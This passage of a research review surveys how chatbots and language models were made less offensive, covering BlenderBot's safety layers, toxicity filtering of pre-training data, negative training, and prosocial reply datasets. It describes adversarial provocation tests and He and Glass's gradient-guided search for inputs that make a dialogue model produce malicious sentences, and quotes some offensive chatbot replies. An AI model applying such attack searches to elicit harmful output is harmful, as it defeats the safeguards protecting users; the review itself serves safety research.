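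The automatic scores probably make both filtering and changed targets look better than they are. The classifiers Xu and colleagues built to find offensive examples were trained on the same three labelled datasets as the older classifier that scored the replies. If both miss a kind of insult, it stays in the training data and the model isn't penalised for producing it. The team recognised this problem for two-stage models, which would get perfect scores if the same classifier checked and graded their replies, so they evaluated those models only with human judgement. They published no human judgements for filtering.

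### Labels and blocked words

In a 400-million-parameter model before fine-tuning, setting the control token, a label attached to every training example, to "safe" reduced the rate of flagged replies from 16.1% to 6.1%. Removing flagged examples had almost the same effect, but using the token keeps all the training text. However, the model had also learned to associate the "unsafe" label with flagged text, and 74.4% of its replies were flagged when the token was set to "unsafe".

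The team also tried labels for conversational style. The classifier flagged 3.8% of replies with the label "calm", fewer than with "safe", and 85.9% with "cruel". In the adversarial test, judges accepted 60.0% of the calm model's replies and 62.2% of those from a similar model with no style set. The calm label made no difference, but a "hostile" label made the chatbot much worse under provocation, reducing the figure to 21.1%.

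Adding the "safe" label only during the fine-tuning of the large model also had little effect, lowering its rate on Reddit contexts from 10.0% to 8.0%. A label that discouraged words such as "he" and "she" lowered it more, to 5.3%, although the team had designed that label to reduce gender bias. In the adversarial test, the model's result stayed at 55.6% with this label.

Blocking listed words hardly helped. The team made BlenderBot's beam search skip any candidate reply containing a forbidden word or phrase. This eliminated the listed words, but the classifier still flagged 9.1% of the replies to Reddit contexts with one list and 7.9% with another, compared with 10.0% without blocking. The model could be offensive using only permitted words, and the team dropped the method.

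### Checking messages while the chatbot runs

In the two-stage models, BlenderBot's training stayed the same, but the system changed the subject whenever a classifier flagged a message from the user or the bot. The substituted reply then became part of the context for the rest of the conversation.

The team tried this with several classifiers. The "2019" classifier in the table is the older one. The "new" one was trained on the same labelled messages, starting from a better pre-trained network. For the "expanded" version, the team had an earlier classifier label a large number of Reddit comments and crowdworker conversations, then trained on these labels as well. The "provocation" classifier added the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. A separate topic classifier detected politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex or dating, whether or not the messages were offensive.

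The table compares the results with those for changed targets. The Wikipedia column comes from the 2021 version of the study, in which the models answered 180 Wikipedia comments from a collection that other researchers had gathered to study personal attacks. The last two columns come from the ordinary chats used to judge engagingness. Judges who had no preference on average would choose each model 50% of the time.

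| Model | Acceptable, adversarial test | Acceptable, Wikipedia comments | Preferred to BlenderBot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 55.0% | 67.8% | – | – |
| Changed targets, new classifier | 75.6% | 99.4% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Changed targets, expanded classifier | 78.3% | 100.0% | 49% | 0.5% |
| Changed targets from the start of pre-training | 68.3% | 100.0% | 45% | 0.0% |
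| Two-stage, topic classifier only | 73.3% | – | 37% | 8.0% |
| Two-stage, 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 98.3% | 55% | 4.9% |
| Two-stage, expanded classifier | 83.9% | 97.8% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Two-stage, new classifier | 87.2% | 98.3% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Two-stage, new and topic classifiers | 92.2% | – | 50% | 8.0% |
| Two-stage, provocation classifier | 94.4% | 97.8% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Two-stage, provocation and topic classifiers | 96.6% | – | 51% | 4.8% |

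The fairest comparison is between models that used the same classifier in different ways. Judges accepted 75.6% of replies when the new classifier prepared the training data and 87.2% when it checked messages directly. With the expanded classifier, the figures were 78.3% and 83.9%. Models trained on altered examples apparently did not learn everything the classifier could detect. But the quality of the classifier mattered as much as the method, since a two-stage model with the 2019 classifier did no better than the best model with changed targets.

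The provocation classifier had an advantage in this test because its training data came from the same collection effort as the test conversations, with similar workers and chatbots. No one had tried to outwit it either, because it did not exist until that collection was over, so its 94.4% may overstate how well it would resist people who had time to study it. Among the systems that workers attacked live during data collection, the two-stage model with the new classifier gave offensive replies 9.9% of the time, the corresponding model with changed targets 19.3%, and the original BlenderBot 29.4%. This is the same order as in the fixed test, but Xu and colleagues warn against reading much into these rates because the workers' skill varied during the collection.

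Adding the topic classifier to the provocation classifier raised the number of acceptable replies from 170 to 174 out of 180. A difference of four replies is too small to show a real improvement.

On the Wikipedia comments, the ranking of the two methods reversed, and the models with changed targets scored almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues call this test non-adversarial, meaning that nobody wrote the messages to trick a chatbot. But every safety classifier in the study had been trained on comments from the same Wikipedia collection, so the near-perfect scores mostly concern a kind of abuse that was already well covered in the classifiers' training data.

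The remaining failures of the best systems contained little that a classifier could catch. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, the two-stage model replied, "I live in the U.S. and I hate it here." When asked whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, it said it didn't know if it could. Neither exchange contains abusive language. Xu and colleagues asked whether a failure rate of 3.4% under attack is acceptable for a chatbot in public use, but did not answer.

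### What safety cost in conversation

Most of the safer models were about as engaging as the original BlenderBot. The only statistically significant difference in the table was for the topic classifier used alone, which judges preferred only 37% of the time. It changed the subject in 8% of replies during ordinary chats, presumably including some where users mentioned their faith or an illness. Combining it with the new safety classifier brought the preference back to 50% even though the subject changed just as often, and the team could not explain why.

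The wording of the substitute reply also mattered. One model trained with changed targets learned to apologise and say it was unsure how to respond. Judges preferred it to BlenderBot only 40% of the time, a significant loss. Suggesting another subject at least gives the user something new to discuss.

DialoGPT did far worse than any of these, at 24%, and was no safer than BlenderBot in the adversarial test. Across the models, being dull did not make a chatbot safe, and Xu and colleagues concluded that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging.

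The evidence for that conclusion is limited because the people in the engagingness chats were behaving well. In those chats, the two-stage model with the provocation classifier changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies. The rest came from BlenderBot unchanged, so judges could hardly have preferred one model to the other. The test shows that the protection makes chats barely worse for polite users, but it provides little evidence about people who want to discuss being insulted at work or a news story involving racism, and whose messages the classifier might flag.

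Facebook used both changed training targets and output checks in its next chatbot, BlenderBot 2. In Engadget's *Facebook’s BlenderBot chat AI*, a company researcher explained that the model had learned to recognise contexts likely to lead to an offensive reply, and that a classifier also checked the messages on both sides. ParlAI's project page, *BlenderBot 2.0*, reports that at least one detection tool flagged 5.00% of the model's replies in an adversarial setting, compared with 23.33% for the first BlenderBot. The developers still recommended running the new model with a separate safety layer. BlenderBot 2 also differed from its predecessor in its memory, web search and training data, so the improvement can't be credited to changed targets alone.

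### Can a model answer abuse it has never seen?

Xu and colleagues at Facebook had a theoretical reason to doubt filtering. People are more hostile to chatbots than to each other. The researchers cite a 2015 study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person, and older work suggesting that one in ten conversations with a chatbot contains unprovoked abuse. Any public chatbot will therefore receive offensive messages. If the developers have deleted all such messages and their replies from the training data, the model has no example of a good answer. It falls back on the general tendencies of dialogue models to copy words from the context and to agree with the user, which are both harmful when the user is being offensive.

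Roller and colleagues made a shorter version of this argument a few months earlier, when they presented BlenderBot. They wrote that filtering the training data would not solve the problem because a model that copies its context could still respond unsafely to an unsafe message.

The examples in the 2020 study fit the argument but do not test it. When a user said that they made fun of old people because they were gross, BlenderBot agreed that old people were gross and added that it liked to play with its dogs in the park. But BlenderBot had trained on unfiltered Reddit, which contained plenty of abuse, so its failure cannot show how a model trained without abuse would respond. The team could have tested this directly by putting the filtered models through the 180 adversarial conversations, but did not. The nearest evidence is the 5.8% of flagged replies that remained after filtering, which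 shows only that the filter was not sufficient.

The argument also applies only to the kind of filter the study used, which deleted an example if its context was offensive, even when the response was a calm rebuttal. The study did not include a filter that deleted only offensive responses, which would have kept the rebuttals for the model to imitate.

Later experiments on general language models support part of the argument. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of web text. All the models then received the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and then harmless training on mathematics. Afterwards, the model pre-trained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model pre-trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding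 rewritten versions of the unsafe text, examples of refusals and explanations of why the content was harmful lowered the figure to 20.0%.

Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on safe text did worse because it never saw unsafe patterns and so never learned how to respond to them. This is the Facebook team's argument applied to pre-training. However, keeping only the safest text also removes facts and variety, which could have weakened the model in other ways. The experiment also measured compliance with harmful requests, while Xu and colleagues studied offensive replies in casual conversation.

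*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) comes closer to the original question because it measures toxic language. The researchers mixed varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, into a clean collection of web pages. More 4chan text made the pre-trained model more toxic. But once the researchers steered the models away from toxic output, those trained on more 4chan text became less toxic than the others, up to a point. Their internal representations also separated toxic from harmless text more clearly, which suggests that a model needs to train on some abusive text to recognise what it should avoid.

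The argument does not hold for everything a developer might want to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted medical words and phrases from the training text of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, then taught it to refuse medical questions. The filtering made refusal easier to teach. The model refused new medical questions about twice as often as a model trained on the unfiltered text, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. When they removed whole documents instead, the model generalised badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

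Rathi and Radford explain the difference by the kind of distinction the model has to make. A model trained without medical terms can identify a medical question just by its unfamiliar words. Toxic messages mostly use familiar words in a toxic way, like the sneer about kitchens in the bread thread. In a further experiment that fits this account, the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but they had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, where both kinds of text were unfamiliar.

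*Deep Ignorance* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Filtering gave lasting protection against dangerous biological knowledge, but the evidence it reviews shows no such protection against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. A model that lacks the facts about a pathogen cannot supply them even if it tries to answer, but it needs no special knowledge to agree with a bigoted user.

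## Other experiments on removing text before training

Suppose a developer has 10 million exchanges from a forum, and 4% of them are offensive. (The numbers are invented.) A filter removes 80% of the offensive exchanges and 5% of the clean ones. It removes more clean exchanges (480,000) than offensive ones (320,000) because the data contains far more clean exchanges. Of the 9.2 million exchanges that remain, 80,000 (0.87%) are offensive.

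The rate of offensive exchanges is now about a fifth of what it was, but a model that imitated the remaining data perfectly would still give about 8,700 offensive replies per million. A stricter filter might catch 95% of the offensive exchanges and wrongly remove 20% of the clean ones. That would lower the rate to 0.26% but discard 1.92 million clean exchanges. Running the first filter again would not help, because it cannot recognise the 80,000 offensive exchanges it missed. These would include remarks like the sneer about kitchens. Some training text also has harmful effects that inspecting its content would not reveal.

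### A small model trained on "clean" data

In *#MeToo* (2018), Cercas Curry and Rieser tested how chatbots respond to sexual harassment. They estimated that users sent sexually explicit messages in about 4% of 360,000 conversations from a university chatbot competition. They condensed a sample of these messages into 35 prompts and sent these to commercial assistants, rule-based chatbots, data-driven chatbots and, for comparison, chatbots built for adult entertainment. Two annotators sorted the 689 replies into types such as refusal, flirtation and nonsense.

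To test whether biased data causes bad replies, as Henderson and colleagues had suggested, the researchers also trained their own sequence-to-sequence model on 20,000 message-and-reply pairs from Reddit, filtered for swear words with a hand-made list. When they asked this model about the size of its breasts, it replied, "How about you ask me?" They classed its replies as ones that people could take as flirtatious. They concluded that, since the data was clean, the problem was the way people construct meaning from context rather than bias in the data.

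The experiment can't support that conclusion because the researchers did not train a second model on the uncleaned pairs, so nobody knows whether the cleaning changed anything. A list of swear words also misses innuendo, since people flirt in ordinary words. And 20,000 pairs are very few for a chatbot, compared with the 147 million dialogues used to train DialoGPT.

The data-driven systems in the study mostly gave ungrammatical or incoherent replies. When a nearly random reply follows a sexual question, a reader may well see it as flirtation. "How about you ask me?" would seem odd but innocent after a question about bread. Cercas Curry and Rieser may therefore be right about this reply, but we can learn little from that about a fluent chatbot.

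### A quarter of the Reddit data

Microsoft filtered out far more text for *GODEL* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2022), its successor to DialoGPT for conversations with a purpose, such as finding a restaurant. The researchers blocked a list of words, dropped replies that looked like trolling (for example, because they had many downvotes) and excluded whole communities that Reddit had banned or that were marked as unsuitable for work. This left 25% of the original data. They still expected it to contain social bias and other toxicity that didn't use overtly offensive terms, and warned that GODEL might give harmful replies, especially when provoked.

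DialoGPT had already shown this problem. It had trained on the same Reddit dialogues, and its offensive replies rarely contained a listed profanity.

Peng and colleagues asked judges to compare the safety of replies from GODEL and T5, the Google model they had built GODEL's smaller versions from. Both models were first trained on 50 sample dialogues for each task. The judges found GODEL's reply safer in 27.4% of the comparisons and T5's in 16.5%, with no preference in the rest. But this doesn't test the filter, because T5 wasn't trained on the Reddit data at all. Testing the filter would have required another GODEL trained on the unfiltered data. The judges also hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and their instructions counted an incomprehensible reply as unsafe.

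### Quality is a different target

Developers also filter text for reasons unrelated to offence. In 2019, Csáky and colleagues removed generic utterances, which fit almost any conversation, from dialogue data so that a chatbot would give more varied replies. Such a filter can leave insults in the data if they are specific enough.

For web text, the usual quality filter is a classifier that favours pages resembling trusted sources. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested one that Google had used for its own language models. It scores text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. For this and other tests, they pre-trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of two large text collections, C4 and the Pile, that differed in age, sources or filtering.

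Removing the 27% of C4 with the worst quality scores improved the models' answers to questions by 1.2% on average. It also raised a combined measure of toxic output by 11.1%, and filtering at every other quality threshold raised it too. Books may be part of the reason, because in the Pile they score well for quality but contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. However, removing the *best* text from C4 also raised toxic output, by 9.7%, and Longpre and colleagues concede that a single quality score cannot explain both results.

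*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) questions whether developers with plenty of computing power but little fresh text should filter for quality, since every filter reduces the amount of data. The paper uses "harmful" to describe data that makes a model less accurate, such as false text that looks just like reliable text. The researchers did not find much of this in Common Crawl, the web archive from which developers usually take pre-training text, but this finding does not show how much abuse the archive contains.

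### Toxicity filters on pre-training text

To filter out toxic text, Longpre and colleagues removed either every document containing a word on a blocklist or every document above a chosen score from Perspective, a tool that rates text from 0 to 1 by how likely people are to find it toxic. The table compares their results for filtered versions of C4 with those for the model trained on all of C4. To measure how well a model recognises toxicity, they fine-tuned it on labelled messages and tested it on new ones.

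| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Documents with a listed word | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
| The least toxic documents | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

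The strictest filter halved toxic output but also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. The loss was greatest on messages that people had written to fool classifiers, where the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The model trained without the *least* toxic documents recognised toxicity best. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend this reverse filtering to developers of moderation tools. They note that the poorer answers to questions may simply result from having less training text.

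The word list discarded more text than a Perspective filter but reduced toxic output by about the same amount. It discarded 21% of the text, compared with 14% for Perspective. In the Pile, it discarded 29%, compared with 19%.

Removing whole sources from the Pile had smaller effects. Removing books reduced toxic output by 6.2%. Removing chat logs, emails, subtitles and similar conversational text hardly changed it, but that text made up only 1.2% of the Pile. Removing Wikipedia raised toxic output by 4.2%, presumably because the rest of the Pile is less polite.

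Perspective both selected the training text and graded the output, so these reductions probably look larger than they are. The automatic scores in Facebook's comparison of filtered messages and authors had a similar weakness.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tried much stricter filters two years earlier. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on all of C4 and on the 85%, 57% and 22% of its documents with the lowest toxicity scores. They also tried an output check on the unfiltered model, generating up to four continuations and stopping at the first one that a separate classifier scored as clearly non-toxic. If none passed, they used the least toxic one. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic according to Perspective.

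| Model | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| 85% of C4 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 57% of C4 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| 22% of C4 | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| All of C4, with output check | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| 22% of C4, with output check | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Only about 0.6% of the documents in C4 are toxic, but when given a toxic prompt, the model trained on all of C4 nearly always produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts. This is a strict measure because a single toxic continuation is enough to count.

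Even the strictest training filter did worse than the output check. This was despite the filter's advantage of selecting training text with Perspective, the same tool used to grade the results. Using both the filter and the output check gave the best result.

Welbl and colleagues then had people rate samples of the output. The raters confirmed that all the methods reduced toxicity, but after strong filtering or checking, they often disagreed with Perspective's high toxicity scores. Some of the toxicity reported in the lower rows of the table may therefore be due to Perspective's errors.

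### Whose text a filter removes

Classifiers used to filter text wrongly flag African-American English as offensive more often than other English. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured how such classifiers and their training data affect a language model. This group, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, was separate from the Facebook team.

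They applied four methods to a medium-sized version of GPT-2. One trained the model further on comments labelled as non-toxic, which resembles training on filtered data. The other three changed or selected the model's output during decoding. The study therefore did not test a filter on pre-training text, though its explanation would apply to such a filter.

The researchers took harmless tweets in African-American English and rewordings of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. They also collected harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". For each set, they calculated the model's perplexity, which rises as the model gives the text a lower probability. The methods that change the model's probabilities raised perplexity on all the harmless tweets, but much more on those in African-American English or about minorities. One method raised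 perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets about minorities. Another method has an adjustable strength. Perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-Aligned English without this method, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting tested. Crowdworkers also found that the treated models drifted off topic more often than the original GPT-2 when a prompt was in African-American English.

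Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments behind all four methods. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for rudeness. Minorities also receive a lot of abuse, so words for them are common in toxic comments. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat both the dialect and words for minorities as signs of toxicity. The researchers cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

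Welbl and colleagues, whose methods included filtering the pre-training data, also found that reducing toxicity made their models worse at text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. How much a dialect loses depends on how strict the filter is. If the filter in the invented example wrongly removed 10% of the clean exchanges in a dialect instead of 5%, the dialect's share of the data would barely change. But a filter that keeps only 22% of all text could easily keep just 11% of the text in that dialect, which would halve the dialect's share.

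### Is it better to remove bad text or keep it?

Removing bad text also reduces the amount of training text, and few experiments separate the two effects. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separates them using small models trained on a corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping these sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. When the same number of harmless sentences were dropped instead, performance fell by as much but bias did not, so the reduction in bias came from removing toxic or hateful content rather than from training on less text.

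The same researchers also had a large model rewrite the toxic sentences while keeping their meaning. This slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten text introduced the large model's own style and biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting made both the training data and the models trained on it substantially less toxic. In its method, a small model trained on toxic data identifies toxic words, and their probability is lowered while a model rewrites the text. The two results do not contradict each other, because this paper measured toxicity and the BabyLM experiment measured bias.

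The best evidence for keeping bad text unchanged comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, which mixed 4chan posts into clean web pages. The researchers trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough 4chan text to make up 5% to 25% of the total. Because the amount of clean text never changed, a shortage of it cannot explain the results. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the influence of chance.

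They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, mainly steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it while the model writes. The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts about 13 demographic groups.

| Treatment after pre-training | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
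| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Training on instructions with good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any treatment, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic, as the theory of imitation predicts, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The gain was small from instruction training and large from preference training, and today's assistants usually receive both.

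Strong steering also harmed the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than it harmed the clean model's. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, because these harm ordinary prediction about equally. The 4chan model then scores 8.2 and the clean model 19.8, still a clear advantage for the 4chan model. But the advantage disappears on a second set of prompts, designed to draw out toxic continuations, where the scores are 14.3 and 13.3. The researchers also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts, which succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, a gap that could be due to chance.

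The proposed explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and pushing against one disturbs the others. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other concept. It is 0 when the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it coincides with one of them or points exactly the opposite way. For N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement among them is at least

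√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, this is 0.43. The real values were about 0.8 for common concepts and higher for rare ones. The entanglement of the rare concepts fell towards 0.8 as the researchers added data about them. By analogy, a model that has read little toxic text would store toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with harmless concepts, and would be hard to steer without damage.

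Maini and colleagues kept unsafe text but changed how they presented it to their model. They started with the safest text and made three additions, each of which reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests. With mildly unsafe pages rewritten to explain the risks, the model complied with 33.6% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% after training on ordinary web text. Adding refusal examples based on the worst pages reduced this to 25.1%, and adding lessons on why the content was harmful reduced it to 20.0%.

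During pre-training, Maini and colleagues then inserted a special marker, called a control token, at 5% of the positions in passages their classifier labelled unsafe. As the model generates text, a modified beam search calculates how likely the marker is to come next and discards the half of the candidate texts where it is most likely. With this method, compliance fell to 8.4%. It was about 30% when they introduced the marker only during instruction training.

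All of these figures come from tests after the further training on mathematics. Immediately after instruction training, every model refused almost all harmful requests. The choice of pre-training text therefore had a large effect on refusals only after the further training.

Rathi and Radford found stronger evidence for removal, but they were removing medical knowledge. They measured success by how little computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, the unfiltered version would need less than 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computing power when they removed individual words and phrases, and about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Both kinds of filtering worked better as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They caution that the trend might reverse in much larger models,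 which could learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

They also tested how much a filter's errors matter by flipping some of its labels. Even a small increase in errors made a good filter much less effective. To compensate, they propose setting the filter to remove more text, as in the stricter version of the invented example, and training a larger model, which can learn the wanted subjects from the text that remains. This worked for medicine, though the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

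Studies of toxicity disagree largely because they measured it at different stages. Filtering the training data reduced toxic output when researchers tested a model straight after pre-training, but keeping some toxic text helped once a model had been steered or trained on preferences. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep these treatments in place, but anyone who downloads the model can switch steering off, and its score would then be 49.5 instead of 41.4.

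## Experiments that teach responses or constrain output

A developer who keeps abusive messages in the training data has to teach the model better replies than the ones people wrote. In early experiments, researchers penalised bad replies or trained chatbots on inoffensive ones. This made the chatbots less rude but gave them few examples of objecting to an offensive remark. They objected far more often once researchers trained them on conversations written to teach this. Developers now train assistants on similar examples and on ratings, and check the output with classifiers that have become much cheaper to run.

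### Lowering the probability of malicious replies

In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) added a training step that lowers the probability of unwanted replies.

The researchers first wrote 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and had a program search for an input that would make the model produce each one. The program starts with an arbitrary input and replaces one word at a time, keeping a replacement if it makes the malicious sentence more probable. Trying every word in the vocabulary would take too long, so the program uses the model's gradients to choose the 100 most promising words and tries only those. The inputs need not be hostile. With a model trained on Ubuntu chats, a message asking for a minute's patience made "no one will help you" a likely reply.

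He and Glass counted a hit when the model found the words of the malicious sentence at least as probable as it finds the words of genuine replies on average. A hit means that the model could easily produce the sentence when it samples its replies, not that it did. After each hit, they adjusted the model's parameters θ twice:

θ ← θ − α ∇ log P(malicious reply | input found)

θ ← θ + αλ ∇ log P(recorded reply | its context)

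The gradient ∇ is the direction in which the log probability of the malicious reply rises fastest, so subtracting it makes that reply less likely. The step size is α. The second update is ordinary training on an example from the corpus, with a weight λ of 0.1 for the Ubuntu chats and 1 for two other collections. Early trials had shown that the model needed this second update to keep its original abilities. The program repeated both updates until the sentence no longer counted as a hit, and it searched for new inputs in each of 20 rounds.

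The first update follows from the goal of reducing the model's rate of bad replies. Let c be 1 for a bad reply and 0 for any other. The rate is the average of c over the model's own replies, and its gradient is the average of c ∇ log P over those replies. Subtracting ∇ log P for each bad reply therefore reduces the rate.

To test whether the effect carried over to other sentences, He and Glass wrote a second list of 500 that they did not use in training. They also tried adding 2,000 machine-made paraphrases to the training list. The table shows the share of sentences for which the program found a working input.

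| Conversations | Training list, before | Training list, after | New list, before | New list, after | New list, after training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu chats | 16.4% | 0% | 12.6% | 2% | 0% |
| Telephone calls | 27.8% | 3.8% | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Film subtitles | 40.7% | 5.8% | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6% |

The new sentences were close to the old ones. For example, the training list had "you are bad" and the new list had "you are really bad". The experiment shows that the effect extends to rewordings, but gives little evidence about other kinds of insult. The search can also miss an input that exists.

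Malicious sentences consist mostly of common words, so penalising whole sentences made the model avoid words such as "you" and "are" in ordinary conversation too. He and Glass then exempted the most common words, so that in "I hate you" only "hate" lost probability. With this change, the models still predicted ordinary replies almost as well, except for the subtitle model, whose perplexity rose from 70.8 to 77.9 without paraphrases.

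They used the same method to reduce dull replies. In the telephone conversations, the model's most common reply made up 37.4% of its output, and negative training reduced this to 12.4%, close to the 10.0% for people. But the new replies were sometimes unrelated to the message. Negative training makes a reply less likely without specifying what should replace it.

### Training on inoffensive replies

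Baheti and colleagues tried to stop DialoGPT from agreeing with offensive Reddit comments by training it further on better replies. Their classifiers labelled five million threads, and for each experiment they kept about 250,000 with confident labels. They trained one model only on replies labelled safe, and another on replies labelled both safe and neutral, meaning they neither agreed nor disagreed with the previous comment. They trained two more models with control tokens for the same properties. The classifiers then scored each model's replies to 500 threads ending in an offensive comment.

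| Model | Offensive replies | Replies that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Original DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% |
| Trained on safe replies | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| Trained on safe and neutral replies | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Control token "safe" | 29.6% | 22.4% |
| Control tokens "safe" and "neutral" | 20.6% | 11.4% |

Training on safe replies nearly halved the rate of offensive ones but made the model agree more often. A classifier probably rates a friendly "I agree" as harmless, so the safe examples may have contained plenty of agreement. BlenderBot, which was trained on polite conversations, had the same weakness.

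Human judges then compared some of the models on 250 threads. The model trained on safe and neutral replies agreed with 17.2% of the offensive comments, down from 21.2% for the original, a difference of ten replies that could be chance. Its offensive replies fell from 26.0% to 18.4%. The model with both control tokens agreed with 21.6% of the offensive comments, no fewer than the original. That model had improved according to the classifier, but the classifier also missed many replies that people recognised as agreement.

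None of these models learned to object. The judges found disagreement in 8.4% of the best model's replies, compared with 7.2% of DialoGPT's. Baheti and colleagues had left disagreeing replies out of the training data because their classifiers could confidently identify only about 10,000 of them in five million threads.

### Writing the missing replies

If people on Reddit seldom object to offensive remarks, or object in ways a classifier cannot recognise, researchers can hire people to write objections. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains 58,137 conversations in which one speaker says something harmful and the other tries to change the first speaker's mind. Crowdworkers wrote the replies, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the harmful side, which spared people from writing abuse.

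Each conversation began with a situation from an existing dataset, such as a parent refusing to get treatment for a sick child. GPT-3 turned it into a message and continued the conversation. A worker then chose or wrote a "rule of thumb" that applied, such as that people should look out for others, and wrote a reply based on it. The researchers wanted replies that asked questions before criticising, showed empathy and suggested what the speaker could do instead. Three other workers checked each conversation for incoherent or harsh replies. The team had 13.9% of the conversations revised after the first check.

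The researchers used this data to train a chatbot called Prost, starting from the same Reddit-trained model as BlenderBot. Prost learned to object by imitating its training examples, just as DialoGPT learned to agree. One version wrote only a reply, while the other first wrote a rule of thumb and then a reply based on it. The table shows how Prost and other chatbots responded to offensive Reddit threads from Baheti and colleagues' collection, according to that team's classifiers.

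| Model | Disagreed | Agreed | Offensive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 6.6% | 13.8% | 29.6% |
| BlenderBot | 14.0% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3 | 11.2% | 18.6% | 41.0% |
| GPT-3 trained to follow instructions | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Prost, reply only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Prost, rule and reply | 38.7% | 4.6% | 19.3% |

Prost disagreed most often when it wrote a rule before replying. The classifier also flagged more of these replies as offensive, but Kim and colleagues suspect that many of the flags were mistakes. A reply that rejects an insult often has to repeat part of it, as in "It's not right to think gays are animals", and classifiers handle negation badly. A developer who chose the model with the fewest flagged replies would therefore pick the version that disagrees less often.

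A chatbot trained only on ProsocialDialog's demonstrations can become negative about everything, so the researchers mixed in six collections of ordinary conversation.

In *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*, Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the expense of writing replies by hand. They replaced each unsafe reply in a dataset of about 11,000 examples with a safe reply from elsewhere in the same dataset. A search program looked for a reply that fitted the message, whereas BlenderBot's changed targets had used a random harmless topic. In samples of 50 examples, three raters found 14 to 16 unsafe replies in the original data and 5 to 7 in the altered versions.

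Raters judged 35 to 39 of the 50 replies relevant when the program matched words and 43 to 47 when it matched by meaning, compared with 45 to 49 originally. When matching words, the program answered a parent whose children's father had been removed for abuse with a remark about shoes and a face mask. The ratings cover small samples of the training data.

### From demonstrations to ratings and written principles

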